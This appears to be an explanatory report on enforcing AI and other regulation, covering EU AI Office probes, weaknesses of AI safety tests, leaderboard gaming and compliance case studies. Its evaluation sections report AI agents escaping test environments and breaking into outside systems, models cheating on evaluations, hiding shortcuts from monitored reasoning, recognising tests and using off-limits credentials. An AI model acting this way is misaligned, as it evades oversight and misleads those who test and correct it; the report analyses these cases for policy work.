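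The AI Office can demand documents from model developers, run its own tests, order changes and impose fines. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but many of them work on research and industrial policy rather than enforcement. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office and national authorities.

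The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models in use. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Some of these companies may not have missed a deadline, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

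A harder case arose in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during security tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

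In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined anyone under its new powers over model developers.

Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the office could still lose the case, however good its investigators are.

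Four months is too short to judge the AI Act by its fines. The GDPR's first major fine, €50 million against Google in France, came eight months after that law took effect, and regulators in that case didn't have to prove how an AI agent had escaped. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that orders to fix problems will outnumber large fines in the first year. An order to stop using a system could cost a company more than a fine.

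Outsiders have limited ways to help with enforcement. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, and people who use it must identify themselves. Insiders can report anonymously through a separate channel, and companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. Leaving these duties out of the public tool makes some sense, since an ordinary user could hardly tell whether a developer had properly assessed the risk of a cyberattack.

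### Which of these problems could money solve?

More money would help most where a regulator already has the legal power and a reliable way to check compliance. A few programmers could test cookie banners across Europe every month. With more staff, the Irish regulator could probably investigate faster, though the courts would still have to hear the appeals. The AI Office could use more engineers to verify what developers tell it.

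Political choices explain some of the other weaknesses. New York's department could have called the technology office on its existing budget. In Brussels, fear of American retaliation may matter as much as staffing. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Even a well-staffed AI Office would need the Commission's political backing to fine OpenAI.

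Only the legislature can fix a gap in a law. New York City's law applies only when software outweighs every other criterion in a decision, so an employer can avoid it by adjusting a percentage. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, covers software whose output is "a substantial factor" in a decision, according to National Law Review. That makes it harder to avoid the law by giving all criteria equal weight, but an inspector would still have to find out how managers actually made their decisions. A city also has little power over software companies based elsewhere, so New York regulates thousands of employers instead of the far fewer companies that sell them the tools.

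Some obstacles would remain even with a willing government and a well-drafted law. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes technical feasibility (whether anyone knows how to do what a rule requires) from institutional feasibility (whether an agency could run the scheme). More funding often helps with institutional problems, but technical ones may require new research.

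Even registration, which seems the easiest scheme to run because developers would only have to list their systems, requires someone to decide which systems belong on the list. Guha and colleagues warn that the criteria, such as compute thresholds, may not track risk. They also expect problems with volume and evasion. An agency could hire more clerks to process the entries, but they could not tell it which ones deserved attention.

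Licensing requires the agency to decide in advance what counts as safe enough. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, because the same model may write poems for one customer and screen job applicants for another. A standard strict enough to protect the applicants would needlessly burden the poetry software. Guha and colleagues add that licensing may protect established companies from competition, which is especially worrying if only those companies have the expertise to advise on the standard.

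They regard auditing as effective but expensive, and dependent on the auditor's independence. Money could pay for audits and for independent auditors, but an auditor also needs a criterion, and for some goals people disagree about what it should be. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in one group are qualified but only 30 in the other, perhaps because of unequal schooling. A tool that makes no mistakes selects 50 and 30, which gives an impact ratio of 0.6. To reach 0.8, it would have to select ten unqualified people from the second group or turn away 13 qualified people from the first. An agency with more staff could measure the ratio and the errors more accurately, but someone would still have to decide which matters more.

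## Do safety tests of AI systems fail in the same way?

AI developers test their models before release, and governments, customers and the developers themselves base decisions on the results. Like an emissions test, a safety test takes place under artificial conditions, and its result is used to predict what will happen when millions of people use the product. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to pollute less during tests than on the road, but an AI model can behave differently in tests and in use even when nobody intends it.

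### How a test result becomes a decision

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models. Buyers and journalists use the scores to compare models, and companies quote them when they launch a product. Benchmarks also have a small role in law. Under the EU's AI Act, they are one factor the European Commission may consider when deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk.

Pre-release evaluations test for dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone attack a computer network. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The US government also tests models before release, but The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* quotes Google describing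 that process as voluntary.

Developers mostly use risk thresholds they set themselves to decide when to add safeguards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and said it was applying its "strongest safeguards yet" (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Google added safeguards to Gemini 4 Argon because it could not rule out that the model would approach several of the company's thresholds without them (thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

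These thresholds often have no number. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did somewhat better on biology tests than earlier models, and the company decided that this was not enough to cross its next threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have been enough. When a limit is unstated, a developer cannot tune a model to it but can decide where it was after seeing the results.

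Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but on a test for dangerous abilities, a low score means they have fewer safeguards to pay for. If the answers to such a test leak into a model's training data, the model will look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. If the testers make too little effort to bring out what the model can do, it will look safer than it is.

### The measurement trap

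In their summer 2026 essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI oversight relies on tests that lose their value as developers and models adapt to them. Part of this is ordinary gaming by developers, who learn what evaluators look for and tune their models to it. Scores can then rise without the models becoming safer or more useful.

The other part can happen without any engineer planning it. Training adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward, so if the reward depends on something like a test, the model can come to fit the test. Developers can also include test questions in the training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed that material from several benchmarks had ended up in the training data for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, which made it harder to tell ability from familiarity with the questions.

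Gasser and colleagues go further and write that models adapt while evaluators are testing them, with no human in between. That is too strong for most tests, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed during an evaluation and taking a test does not by itself teach it anything lasting. Adaptation happens when a developer trains a model on similar tasks, or makes several versions and keeps the one with the best score. Companies can keep records of both, and a regulator could ask to see them.

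### Twenty-seven versions for one leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time. Companies care about the ranking because the press and the industry follow it closely.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any versions privately in those months.

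To measure how much this helps, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories scored in between. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is due to luck alone, and luck raises the best score more as the number of attempts grows. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. If Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good, the best score among them would still have been about 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulations suggest larger gains when the versions differ in quality, but its figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from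 twenty in another. Part of any such gain is real, because a conscientious developer would also improve its product by choosing the best version.

Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on a separate test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Some of this gain may benefit people who ask chatbots such questions, but a buyer who took the score as a sign of general ability would have been misled.

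The site's operators replied that they had published their policy on pre-release testing in March 2024, that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public could not use. They also disputed some of the paper's figures. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after suspecting that the site was showing its model too rarely. This is a reason to read their complaints about fairness with some care, but it hardly affects the experiment with identical copies.

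In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place. Meta had disclosed, though not prominently, that it was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the operators added the version that the public could download, it ranked 32nd.

### A penalty that hit the wrong thing

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers and outside evaluators search this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to score well on a task without achieving its purpose. The text is useful evidence partly because nobody normally rewards or punishes a model for what it contains.

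In one training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the work itself became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

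If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The problem had grown by a quarter, but someone who judged progress by the wording alone would have thought it had more than halved.

The run was small and not part of any model Google released. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had described much the same effect a year and a half earlier, in an experiment that deliberately penalised such reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise its models'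 written reasoning. The comparable run resembles Zou's air monitors, whose readings showed no sign of manipulation for pollutants without a legal limit.

Rewarding good behaviour can go wrong in a similar way. In February 2026, Anthropic was training a model with a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model began adding more and more warnings and caveats because they raised its score. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* reports that the company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training before continuing.

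Habits learned in training can distort later tests. The AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five broke the test's rules in some runs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute attributes this mainly to how developers trained the models, because more capable models did not break the rules more often. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* adds that, as far as the institute knows, it caught every case of rule-breaking in its published results.

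Developers can apparently reduce how often models take shortcuts. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the security start-up Gray Swan, which recorded shortcut rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 10% or more for several other companies' models. This counts against the view of Gasser and colleagues that models will inevitably adapt to every test. However, the benchmark has only 25 scenarios, and it is so new that developers have had little time to tune models to it.

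### How far does the comparison with Volkswagen go?

Gasser and colleagues briefly compare AI evaluation to the Volkswagen case, and the analogy fits in several ways. The car's software detected a predictable test and changed the car's behaviour during it, and there was no routine second measurement on the road. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common. AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test of its conduct, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains newer models' improved results in a safety test.

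The analogy is weaker for punishment. People at Volkswagen knew what the software did, and a larger or more likely fine might have stopped them. A model has no money to lose and does not weigh a gain against an expected fine. The developer would pay the fine, but may not know that the model behaves differently outside the test.

A fine can still lead the developer to check more thoroughly for faults. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, a thorough check costs $2 million, and releasing a faulty model always leads to a fine of $50 million. The check saves an average of $5 million in fines, which is more than it costs. If regulators discover only one fault in five, the average saving falls to $1 million and the developer is better off skipping the check. The developer also has less reason to check if regulators punish it for faults that it finds and reports itself.

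An AI model can also behave worse in a test than in ordinary use, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which were cleaner in the test than on the road. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty sets of tasks that had allowed shortcuts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting misbehavior spread to other tasks that looked graded, but the model still behaved well with ordinary users. A regulator who saw only the test results would have judged this model too harshly.

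Car emissions can be measured at the exhaust pipe in agreed units, so researchers needed only two Volkswagens and some portable equipment to show that something was wrong. No comparable quantity exists for whether an AI model is safe, so it is harder to say what a second test should measure.

### Several measures instead of one

Gasser and colleagues doubt that better tests alone will help, because each new test will decay too. They propose instead that oversight bodies supervise the tests themselves, starting with a set of measures that constrain one another. The set would then reveal when a developer had improved one result at the expense of another.

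A single score can hide large differences between models. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, on which Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score. But Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% and GPT-6 Astra had one of 54%. A model hallucinates when it makes up a false answer, so a hospital choosing between the two would want to know these rates.

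Large developers already use several measures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic combined monitoring during training, reviews of the model's use inside the company, tests by three outside bodies, and research on the model's internal workings. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company plans to keep using parallel lines of argument like these while making its tests more realistic.

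Regulators face the difficulty of deciding how to combine safety tests. Suppose a model must pass six tests, each of which catches half of unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If the tests err independently, an unsafe model has a 1.6% chance of passing all six, but 26% of safe models will fail at least one. If all six have the same blind spot, an unsafe model may pass them all, and the extra five tests add very little. Six tests by one company's staff are more likely to share a blind spot than six by different organisations, which is why Gasser and colleagues also want evaluators with different incentives.

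A regulator could weigh all the evidence and use its judgement, as developers increasingly do. thezvi thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one that only wants to look safe. Relying on judgement also leaves the regulator with no clear line to enforce. If the regulator publishes a formula for combining the measures, developers once again have a single score to aim at.

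### Expiry dates and reviews

Gasser and colleagues also want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date, after which a test would no longer be accepted unless someone showed that it still worked. No major AI law seems to require this yet, but private organisations often replace their tests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis overhauled its index and added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight.

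The drop may mean that Chinese developers had tuned their models to the old tasks, or only that the new tasks suit expensive American models better. On a private leaderboard, this question matters mainly to enthusiasts. If legal duties had depended on the index, dozens of companies could have crossed a legal threshold without changing anything, and some would have sued. Giving tests expiry dates also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. And a new test may work for only a few years, as Europe found when it replaced its old fuel test.

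A standing review would look for signs that a test is failing before its expiry date. Gasser and colleagues list several, including a sudden run of near-perfect scores, top models bunching together, and benchmark gains that do not show up in real use. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI in medical devices as an example of oversight that revises itself. Under that guidance, a manufacturer plans in advance how it will change a device and check each change. This is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because the plan covers changes to the device and does not test whether the agency's own measures still work.

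By the spring of 2026, even Anthropic, a very well-funded company, was creating new training tasks faster than its tools and staff could check them, and faults were accumulating faster than anyone fixed them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt much of its review system, and found problems in more than 10% of the task sets it was using. Xataka reports that human reviewers had dismissed some real faults as false alarms.

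Public bodies would face the same problem with smaller budgets. The AI Security Institute's study of rule-breaking involved 2,375 test runs. If each record took 20 minutes to read, one reviewer would need about 20 working weeks. The institute shortens this by having another AI model pick out suspicious runs, but then someone has to check how well that model picks them out.

The leaderboard would be much cheaper to fix. Singh and colleagues recommend that its operators publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. This would require no new tests and hardly any staff, but it could annoy the companies whose models attract the site's visitors.

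### Watching after release

A test before release can cover only a small number of situations. If a model behaves well in $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 would use files or passwords it was not supposed to use, and it did so in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. Even if it had never failed in 1,800 trials, its true failure rate could still have been one in 600. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar tasks a day would fail more than 1,600 times a day. A tester would need three million trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million, which is impractical before release but might take only days afterwards. These calculations also assume that the trials resemble real use, which a measurement trap puts in doubt.

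The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents and keep monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale, though most of the rules for such systems do not apply yet. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in a March 2026 report that testing before release had become much more sophisticated, while monitoring afterwards had lagged behind. Gasser and colleagues write that the field still lacks proven methods and even a common vocabulary. NIST divides the work into six kinds of monitoring, from security to large-scale effects on society, and each needs different experts.

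Developers already have much of the data, because they record how people use their models so that they can catch abuse. Giving a regulator access would cost less than collecting the data again, but the records contain private conversations and business secrets, so someone would have to remove these or restrict who can see them. The regulator would also depend on the developer to hand over complete records, and open models that people run on their own computers may leave no central record.

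Monitoring after release finds a fault only once it has begun to do harm. A regulator can tolerate that when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but it still has to rely mainly on tests before release when a model might help someone build a biological weapon.

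## Where has control worked at large scale, and will AI make it cheaper?

Officials have found ways to enforce some rules at large scale without watching everyone. American power stations have reported their emissions hourly since the 1990s, and nearly all obey the limits that depend on those reports. Denmark's income tax and the worldwide ban on ozone-destroying chemicals also work with little cheating. Regulators have hardly begun to watch AI models in everyday use.

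### Power stations that report every hour

The US Acid Rain Program limits sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that acidifies lakes and forms fine particles in the air. EPA issues a limited number of allowances, and a power station must hold one for each ton it emits in a year. Its owner can cut emissions or buy allowances from a company with spare ones. EPA can't enforce the limit unless it knows how many tons each chimney emitted.

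Coal-fired stations therefore have instruments in their chimneys that measure the gas continuously. The companies send the hourly figures to the EPA every quarter, and the EPA publishes them. Stations that burn natural gas, which contains very little sulphur, can calculate their emissions from the fuel.

Someone could still switch off an instrument when emissions are high. The federal rule *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR) requires a company to fill each gap in its data with an estimate, which rises as gaps become longer or more frequent.

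| Share of hours with valid readings | Sulphur dioxide concentration the company reports for a gap |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: the average of the hours just before and after. Longer: at least the level that only a tenth of recent hours exceeded |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the average of the hours just before and after. Longer: at least the level that only a twentieth of recent hours exceeded |
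| 80% to 90% | The highest reading in the last 720 hours of valid data |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the station could produce |

The outdoor air monitors that Mu, Rubin and Zou studied could miss a quarter of their readings without consequence. A power station whose monitor missed that many over a year would end up reporting the highest concentration it could produce, unless it could prove that its pollution controls were working in the missing hours.

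The top row leaves a small loophole. A station with a good record could switch off its monitor during dirty hours, a few at a time and up to about 438 a year, and report the average of the cleaner hours on either side. Few seem to do so. EPA (2021) found that 99.4% of the data from 2015 to 2019 came from real measurements, and companies had estimated the sulphur dioxide concentration in only 0.9% of hours. Even if the true concentration in those hours was three times the reported one, the annual total would be less than 2% too low.

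EPA can impose penalties without an investigation. In 2025, the penalty was $5,053 for each ton over the limit (Federal Register, 2025). The company must pay it "without demand", so EPA doesn't have to send a bill or win a case. The company must also give up extra allowances. For most of the program's first decade, an allowance cost roughly $100 to $200, and the penalty was more than ten times as high. Because excess emissions were almost certain to be detected, it made no sense for a company to cheat by simply emitting too much.

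EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) puts power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions at 852,000 tons in 2022, 93% less than in 1995. The program caused only part of that drop, because later rules were stricter and cheap natural gas replaced much of the coal. EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) reports that every station in the program held enough allowances in 2022, but allowances cost almost nothing by then. At EPA's 2023 auction, one company bid two cents each for 125,000 allowances, and the whole sale raised $5,510. Compliance in the mid-2000s is better evidence, because it was also nearly complete when the price of an allowance went above $1,000.

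The program costs companies far more than it costs the government. EPA's 2025 cost statement, *Acid Rain Program under Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*, estimates that monitoring and reporting cost the industry about $286 million a year and EPA about $4 million. Spread over 3,243 generating units, that is about $88,000 per unit for the companies and $1,200 for EPA. Software runs more than 1,000 checks on a company's data before the company can submit them, and EPA expects to make at most five field audits a year, though state agencies make others. Most of EPA's $4 million pays for its computer system, which would probably cost little more if there were twice as many power stations. EPA's cost per station therefore falls as the number of stations grows, mainly because the companies pay for nearly all the work done at the chimney.

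Testers also have to check the instruments by comparing each one with a separate measurement. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* reports that the monitors passed 98.1% of these tests in the program's first 18 months. The companies hire the testers, as polluters did in Gujarat, so the pass rate alone is not very reassuring. But anyone who knows how much coal a power station burned and how much sulphur the coal contained can estimate the station's sulphur emissions, so misreporting them by a large amount is risky.

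The same technology has worked less well in China. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from chimney monitors at power stations with satellite data. Where the new limits were strictest, the monitors recorded large reductions in SO2 that the satellite data did not confirm.

### Income that someone else reports

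Tax authorities deal with far more people than the EPA does. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the rest unaudited.

An earlier version of the paper gives the results. Where an employer, bank or other third party had reported the income to the government, taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3% of it. Where the government had only the taxpayer's word, they evaded tax on 37%. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, the overall rate was only about

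$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 37\% \approx 2.1\%.$$

Nearly nine tenths of the evasion came from the 5% of income that no third party reported. Actual evasion on that income may be higher, because auditors can miss cash payments.

The year after the audits, the tax authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, reports that announcing a high chance of an audit brought in substantial extra revenue. It also reports the economists' conclusion that low evasion in rich countries owes more to third-party reporting than to honesty. Otherwise it is hard to explain why people are honest about their salary but not about their side business, unless the self-employed are very different from other people.

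Third-party reporting works because the third party usually has little to gain from lying. An employer that understates its wage bill overstates its taxable profit. It could agree with its staff to pay part of their wages in cash, but Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) argued in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that this is risky in a large firm, where any one of hundreds of employees could reveal it. This is an unusual case of control getting easier as the regulated firm grows.

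Checking tax returns against third-party records works less well when taxpayers can adjust a figure the records don't cover. Ecuador's tax authority told firms that third-party records showed more revenue than they had declared. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that the firms that responded declared more revenue, but also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar. Denmark's tax authority had a similar gap in its checks. Between 2012 and 2015 it refunded about 12.7 billion kroner (nearly $2 billion) of dividend tax to foreign claimants, most of whom had never owned the shares, because it didn't check the claims against independent records.

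### Honest monitors, selective cleaning

Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which rewarded them for days below a certain level. Ghanem and Zhang's *Effortless Perfection* (2014) found suspicious patterns around that level in the 2001 to 2010 figures of about half the cities it examined. From 2012 the government introduced automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing and the public.

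In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues compared each city's figures just before and just after the change. Reported levels of coarse particles jumped by 35% on average and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no such jump, so the air had not suddenly got worse. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people would have protected themselves more if the earlier figures had been accurate.

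Automation reduced falsification of the readings, but each monitor measured only the air around it. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that officials concentrated their efforts near the monitors. The pattern is even clearer in rivers, because a monitor there can detect only pollution released upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) found that factories just upstream of water monitors released at least 57% less oxygen-depleting pollution than factories just downstream.

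This pattern across places resembles the one Zou found across days in the United States, where the air was cleaner on days when monitors ran. The effort may still be worthwhile, since the government put many air monitors in city centres, where cleaner air helps the most people. But the average of all the monitors would overstate the improvement in the country as a whole. Cities also later regained influence over the readings by giving other work to the companies that ran the monitors.

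### The worldwide ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once in hundreds of millions of refrigerators, spray cans and pieces of foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers.

Nobody had to inspect kitchens. Only a small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. The treaty defines a country's consumption as

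$$\text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports},$$

so a government can control it by watching factories and ports.

Complying was also affordable, and refusing to join limited a country's trade. Large producers could develop substitutes and expected to profit from selling them. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that refused to join, and they restricted trade with those countries in products containing CFCs. Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply, and richer ones have paid more than $4 billion into a fund to help them switch.

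The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors of its own, and for several years someone broke its ban on CFC-11 on a large scale. Countries had agreed to stop producing the chemical, widely used to make foam, by 2010. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found from air samples that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Foam makers there told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

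China then cracked down. In a second study, Montzka and colleagues (2021) found that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, back to their level before the cheating. Compliance with the ban recovered after a serious breach, though nobody noticed the breach for about five years. Researchers could detect it only because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so it can be measured far from the factory that released it.

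### What made control work?

The regulators in these cases mostly avoided having to watch millions of separate parties. Denmark has millions of taxpayers but far fewer employers and banks, and there were far fewer CFC factories than refrigerators. A government may therefore not need to watch millions of parties if the conduct it cares about passes through a few places, but these cases don't show that it could watch that many cheaply.

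The US and allied governments use AI chips as a point of control because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. But a CFC does the same damage wherever it escapes, whereas a chip may train a dangerous model or a harmless one. A narrow point of control helps less when the thing being controlled is only loosely related to the harm. Tons of sulphur dioxide and kroner of income are much closer to what legislatures wanted to limit or tax.

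Monitoring a few places is also not enough on its own. China's power stations had continuous monitors and strict limits, but apparently too little independent data to prevent misreporting. Self-employed Danes faced the same penalties as employees but evaded far more tax. In both cases, regulators seem to have lacked a second source of information that the regulated party could not easily influence.

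The cost of complying matters too, though its effect is harder to isolate. A power station that could not cut its emissions could buy allowances instead, and most firms that used CFCs eventually had a substitute. Illegal CFC-11 came back where the substitute was more expensive and local authorities weren't checking. Without an affordable legal option, more firms would probably have broken the rules, or their governments would have refused to adopt them.

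Checks also have to be continuous or unannounced. The chimney monitors run all the time, and the Danish tax authority's computers compare employees' figures with third-party reports every year, so power stations and employees can't wait for an unwatched period.

This explanation of the successes may be too neat. Researchers study these four cases partly because control worked in them, and a list of conditions drawn from them will fit them. A better test is to look at a setting where a regulator can observe almost everything at very low cost and see how much the other conditions still matter.

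### Platforms that can see everything

Online platforms come close to such a setting. A company that runs a social network or marketplace can look up nearly anything its users do there, apart from encrypted messages, without a search warrant or surveillance camera. It can remove a post or close an account by changing a database entry. Yet fraud, counterfeit goods and false rumours are common on large platforms, even though these problems can drive users away in the long run.

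The company can look something up and still not know whether it breaks a rule. Software can recognise a copy of a known image of child abuse without anyone viewing it, because the copy matches a stored fingerprint. It is much harder to tell a threat from a joke, or a counterfeit handbag from a real one in a photograph. Staff in California may also misunderstand a post that would be clear to a reader in Kenya or Luxembourg.

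Small error rates become expensive at this scale. Suppose a platform carries a billion posts a day and one in a thousand breaks a rule. Its software catches 95% of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it will flag 950,000 bad posts and about ten million acceptable ones, so more than nine in ten flags are mistakes. If a person spends 30 seconds on each flagged post, the company needs about 13,000 reviewers working seven hours a day. It could delete every flagged post without review, but then it would remove about ten million acceptable posts a day.

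The company may also not want to act on what it knows. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. A company spokesman called the estimate rough and too broad. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans, but lowering it also cost Meta revenue, so the company had a financial reason to keep it high.

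Platforms have a narrow point of control and constant observation, but they often lack a measure that closely tracks the harm and a checker with no stake in the result. Cheaper observation would not supply either, which is a reason for caution about what AI can do for regulators in general.

### Can AI do the paperwork?

AI could reduce the cost of complying with rules even if it didn't reduce the cost of checking compliance. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will soon do much of the work that regulation creates. The paper comes from the Institute for Law and AI, and O'Keefe and Frazier say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI.

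They expect AI agents to track changes in the law, write and file reports, train employees, answer regulators' questions, and test other AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some compliance burdens would remain. Software cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten the wait if a law makes a developer hold a model for six months before releasing it. Some safety tests are also designed to need people.

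The Acid Rain Program gives a rough idea of how much this might save in an older industry. In EPA's cost statement, tasks that someone could do entirely at a computer, such as preparing quarterly reports and answering error messages, account for about $42 million of the industry's $286 million in costs. Most of the rest is spent on buying, testing and maintaining instruments. Even perfect AI agents would therefore save only about 15%, unless they also made the physical work cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier's argument is stronger for laws about AI itself, because much more of the compliance work already happens on computers.

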